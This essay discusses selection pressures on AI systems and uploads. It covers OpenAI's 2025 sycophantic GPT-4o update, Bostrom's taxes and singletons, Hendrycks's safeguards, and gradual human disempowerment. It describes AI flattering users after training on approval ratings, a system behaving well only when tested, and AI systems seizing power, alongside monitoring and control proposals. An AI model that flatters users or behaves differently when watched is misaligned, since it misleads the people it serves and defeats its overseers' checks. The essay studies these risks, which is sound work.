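A case from ordinary use involved both processes. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

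OpenAI published an explanation that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

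So far the case is about optimisation, since training adjusted a model towards a flawed score. It also clearly shows the difference between what people deem favourable and what they value. A person may enjoy hearing that a risky business plan is brilliant and give the answer a thumbs-up, then wish a year later that the chatbot had pointed out the risks.

OpenAI then had to choose between the new version and the old one. The new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable results and replaced the old version. It had chosen between variants, as a farmer does when picking a hen, using measures that favoured the more sycophantic one.

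The withdrawal supports Boudry and Friederich's point that developers can select against a trait once they notice it. Hendrycks was also right to warn in 2023 that training on human approval could teach systems to tell people what they want to hear, though OpenAI's account contains no sign that the model was trying to preserve or spread itself. The company could react within days because the flattery was obvious. A version that flattered people a little less might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use.

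## Could selection be steered towards what people value?

Muir's hens became peaceful because he changed the rule for choosing which birds bred. People can also change which variants spread by changing laws, markets and customs.

Suppose two factories make the same paint, and one saves £1 million a year by emptying its waste into a river. If dumping is free, the dirty factory can cut its prices and open more factories that dump their waste too. If the government fines it £2 million a year for dumping, the clean factory expands instead. Bostrom thinks it misleading to describe such policies as "helping the weak and unfit", because how people organise a society partly defines who is fit.

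He sees only two solutions if competition would otherwise eliminate eudaemonic agents. People could prevent fitness-maximisers from arising, or change the conditions so that eudaemonic agents are the fittest in at least some part of the economy.

### Preventing unwanted variants

Advanced societies could probably stop accidental mutations. Bostrom suggests that engineers could encrypt a self-copying machine's control system so that almost any random change would destroy the machine. Uploads could check that a copy was identical to the original before running it, and parents could screen embryos.

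But new variants also arise when people learn, grow up, pick up ideas or enhance their abilities, and when uploads combine parts of different minds. Nobody could predict all the results. Preventing such variants might require a society that banned experiments and never reorganised itself, which Bostrom thinks would be undesirable.

Another problem is that the starting population would already include people eager to copy themselves. They would have to disappear, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make that happen. Making them rarer would only delay the problem. In the growth example, fitness-maximisers who began with one millionth of all resources instead of 1% would still have half after about 1,513 periods instead of 503.

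Bostrom therefore gives prevention a supporting role, for cases where the harm is clear and the remedy is easy and ethical. He mentions laws against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

### Taxing and subsidising

A ban on outsourcing parts of one's mind would protect uploads that kept their minds whole, but it would be expensive, because outsourcing is by assumption the cheapest way to do many tasks. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds.

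Suppose uploads that outsource earn 120 each, uploads with whole minds earn 100, and each type copies itself in proportion to its income. Without a tax, the outsourcers take over. Now suppose a government taxes every outsourcer a fixed amount and divides the money among the whole minds. While whole minds are rare, each receives a large subsidy, so they multiply faster than the outsourcers. The subsidy per mind shrinks as they become common, until both types have the same income and the mixture stops changing:

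| Policy | Eventual share of whole minds | Eventual income of each upload |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0% | 120 |
| Tax of 5 | 25% | 115 |
| Tax of 10 | 50% | 110 |
| Tax of 15 | 75% | 105 |
| Ban on outsourcing | 100% | 100 |

Bostrom would not try to make every agent eudaemonic. Many agents that feel nothing could be harmless or useful, as other species are to people now. He is concerned only with those that would reduce the resources available to eudaemonic agents.

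The tax office would need a test to tell the two types apart, and any test would be a proxy. An upload that only imitated a love of music could collect the subsidy and spend it on copies of itself, so selection would favour good imitations. Bostrom's policy would therefore work only as well as people could recognise minds worth subsidising. Agents would also gain by influencing the officials who wrote the test.

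### Why not leave it to the market?

People who value eudaemonic lives could pay for them without a subsidy. Governments don't normally tax investment to get people to spend their money sooner, and it isn't obvious why they should. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that free exchange would be enough.

One is that fitness-maximisers might become powerful enough to rob eudaemonic agents, either openly or by persuading governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could also rob fitness-maximisers, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain overall.

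Another problem is that values drift. Suppose both types grow equally fast, but in each generation 1% of eudaemonic agents' successors lose their parents' values, while only 0.1% of other agents' successors acquire eudaemonic ones. The eudaemonic share will fall towards 9%, even though neither type is fitter. The share would hold steady only if as many successors gained eudaemonic values as lost them. Bostrom suggests that an upload could reduce the risk with a safety pact. Before altering itself, it would make a copy and give the copy authority to reverse the change if it turned out badly.

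The last is free riding. Suppose a million people would each pay £1,000 to ensure that eudaemonic agents still exist in the distant future, and a fund that could ensure this needs £100 from each of them. Everyone would be £900 better off if they all paid. But if one person's £100 raises the chance of success by one in a million, contributing is worth only a tenth of a penny to that person. So each person keeps the money, and the eudaemonic agents die out even though everyone wanted them to survive.

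These are good reasons to want some public protection, but fitness-maximisers can capture governments, and governments' values drift too. Free riding is the problem governments can solve most directly, because they can make everyone contribute.

### Does it take a singleton?

A country that protects eudaemonic agents may be outgrown by one that doesn't. If one country sets the tax at 10, each of its uploads earns 110, while uploads in an untaxed neighbour earn 120. Starting with equal populations, the neighbour will have about 70% of all uploads after ten periods and 99% after fifty. Selection now acts between countries. Bostrom adds that a country which foresaw this might drop its policy long before it was overrun.

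He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. It would have no outside rivals to punish it for being less productive. It would also have to prevent internal challenges, perhaps with separate tax codes for the two kinds of agent. To stop distant colonies from breaking away, it could give colonists a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on, or postpone settling space until it could do this reliably.

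Bostrom allows an exception for policies that make a country more productive. If people who have friends and hobbies do better work, a country can encourage both without falling behind. A policy that slows growth can also last a long time if the effect is small and the country starts with a lead. A country with ten times its rival's wealth that grows by 2.9% a year, while the rival grows by 3%, will stay ahead for about 2,370 years. Uploads might fit a year's growth into a week, in which case the same lead would last only about 45 years.

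Permanent alliances might save some eudaemonic agents in a war, but Bostrom doesn't treat them as an alternative to a singleton, because an alliance that had beaten everyone else and could enforce basic laws would be one. His other examples of singletons include a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, a very powerful machine, and a shared moral code that ensured its own enforcement.

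This breadth makes the claim easier to accept but less informative. If any arrangement that reliably restrains everyone forever counts as a singleton, then it is true by definition that only a singleton can do so. The claim leaves open how much the members must agree on, and for how long. They might, for example, accept a common minimum tax on outsourcing and run everything else as they liked.

Countries already make limited agreements of this kind without a common ruler. Hendrycks points to treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and credits cooperation on non-proliferation with stopping several countries from building nuclear weapons. But other countries built them anyway, and a country can leave a treaty. If leaving brought faster growth, a single defector could eventually outgrow the rest, as the untaxed neighbour did. Bostrom's argument is therefore strong if competition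 never ends. Over the next few centuries, though, treaties that sometimes fail could still do a lot of good, partly by giving people time to find something better.

### The danger of central control

Bostrom warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He separates the question of which policies to support now from the question of whether only a singleton could ultimately prevent disaster.

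Competition helps remove bad governments, since their rivals may outgrow or defeat them. A singleton would face little competitive pressure, which could allow a ruler's cruelty to survive for as long as music did. Because it could defeat any internal challenge, it could also defeat reformers.

Well-meaning rulers could do lasting harm too. Hendrycks imagines advanced AI arriving in the 1960s and perpetuating the racism, sexism and hostility to gay people that were common then. Today's values probably also have serious faults that people may not yet be able to see. He also worries that a repressive group could build its values into an AI system and use it to watch the public, making it nearly impossible to restore values most people would endorse.

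Bostrom answers some of this by describing a minimal singleton, which would leave people free to experiment with different ways of living and intervene only to protect its constitution. But it is difficult to decide how easy that constitution should be to amend. If it is too easy, people whose values have drifted or determined fitness-maximisers could remove the protection, and if it is too hard, nobody could correct the founders' mistakes.

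### Hendrycks's remedies for AI systems

Hendrycks doesn't expect any one safeguard to be enough on its own. He compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so a stack might block what a single slice would let through.

He begins with the objectives that developers use to train AI systems, which are easy to get wrong. His example is a dog in Paris that people rewarded with a steak in 1908 for rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog rescued several more before people realised it was pushing the children in.

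Developers could avoid committing a system to one moral theory by having it simulate a parliament. If people think there is a 40% chance that utilitarianism is right and a 30% chance each for Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, each theory gets a matching share of the delegates. Utilitarian delegates might want to replace humans with happier machines, which Kantian delegates would forbid. The two groups could agree that the system must leave humans alive and make their lives as good as possible. Humans would do better under this bargain than under either theory alone, though someone would still have to choose the percentages.

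Good objectives can't remove behaviour that a system hides during testing. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests, and an AI system might likewise behave well only when tested. Hendrycks therefore proposes adding an artificial conscience, a separate module that reviews each action the system considers and blocks immoral ones, even when nobody is watching. Other programs could inspect the system's workings for signs of deception.

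An inspection that only checks whether a system is honest could miss a system that deceives itself. Hendrycks mentions a survey in which 94% of academics said they were in the top half of their field, most of them presumably in good faith. A system could likewise sincerely report that a dangerous plan was safe.

Hendrycks's remedies for whole populations of AI systems rely on cooperation. Many systems could band together against any that tried to seize power, much as human groups have resisted would-be tyrants. He calls this an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. It would fail if one system were stronger than all the rest combined, and it would be disastrous if the members turned on humans. He suggests making AI systems depend on human wellbeing to function, but he expects selection to work against this dependence because systems could do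 more without it.

The conscience has the same problem. If it blocks profitable actions, a company that leaves it out will have an advantage, unless a regulator requires one in every system. Hendrycks's call for companies and countries to cooperate and "extinguish competitive pressures" matters more than any of his technical proposals, because without such cooperation, selection will tend to remove any safeguard that puts its user at a disadvantage.

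He also advises against giving AI systems rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's influence over which systems spread. He would avoid building systems that can suffer, so that withholding rights is less likely to wrong anyone. That requires knowing which systems can suffer. If people guessed wrong, they would be controlling the reproduction of beings with interests of their own.

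### Institutions that no longer need people

People may also lose their influence over the institutions that would do the steering. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed people's work.
2. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at almost everything, including making decisions, creating art and keeping others company.
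3. Institutions that replace people with AI systems outcompete those that don't.
4. The institutions that remain have less reason to serve people, who have less power to make them do so.

A king who taxes farmers loses money if they starve. If he taxes data centres instead, he can neglect the farmers without losing money. The theory of reciprocity likewise implies that people with nothing to offer can be neglected without loss to those who neglect them.

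*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, applies similar reasoning to teams of people and models. A person who relies on a model can end up with a distorted view of the world or act on values that are not really their own. If teams in which this happens get more done than people working alone, they will take over more of the work, and less of it will reflect what people value.

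Von Knebel points out in *Tearing at the Seams?* that modern democracy arose under unusual conditions, which may not last. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, compares this danger to the situation in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments earn most of their income from oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. The proposal claims that most of these countries' citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries suggest that a government can provide for people whose labour it hardly needs while giving them little say in how it rules.

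Like Bostrom's tax on outsourcing, a token tax would make it less profitable to replace people. *Position* urges governments to pass one before they lose the incentive to do so. Norway's history supports acting early, since the country was already a democracy when it found oil and has saved much of the income in a fund for its people.

### Would people let this happen?

One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, since somebody must own the companies that get rich. The reader also asked what would stop politicians from winning elections by promising to end such a system. These are fair questions about the early stages, while courts protect shareholders and votes decide who governs. They are weaker objections later, because an institution that no longer needs people might stop enforcing their property rights or counting their votes.

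*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerge, because a slow loss of influence should produce warnings, while a sudden takeover might leave no time to respond. The essay also questions whether handing decisions to AI systems is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a system that shared their values might give them more control over events than they have now.

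Even so, AI systems that each serve one person or country faithfully may fail to stop a race that harms everyone they serve. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a member of Kulveit's team described several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace, but they might also compete to make binding threats first, or a state with a less capable diplomat might reject a complicated treaty for fear of a trap. He wasn't certain, and thought it depended on whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, but nobody has good evidence on that yet.

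People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit's scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and that Kulveit hardly considers organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters have recently gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects highly skilled workers to organise more effectively than the machine-breakers did, and imagines lasting conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced.

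This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, so they are most powerful before AI systems can do the strikers' jobs. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effects were often short-lived. Resistance would probably achieve the most if people used it early to win lasting laws.

Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in the European Union, China and the United States, because their institutions differ. People could then compare the results and copy what worked. But if the places that protected people best grew more slowly, they would face the same pressure as the country that taxed its outsourcers.

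Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit, suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could even be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it with the Industrial Revolution, which reduced the influence of the aristocracy and which few people now regret for that reason. But the people who gained power from the aristocrats could enjoy friendship and music as much as the aristocrats could. The comparison is encouraging only if the AI systems that replace us can also have good lives, and if they treat us at least as well as industrial society treated the aristocracy.
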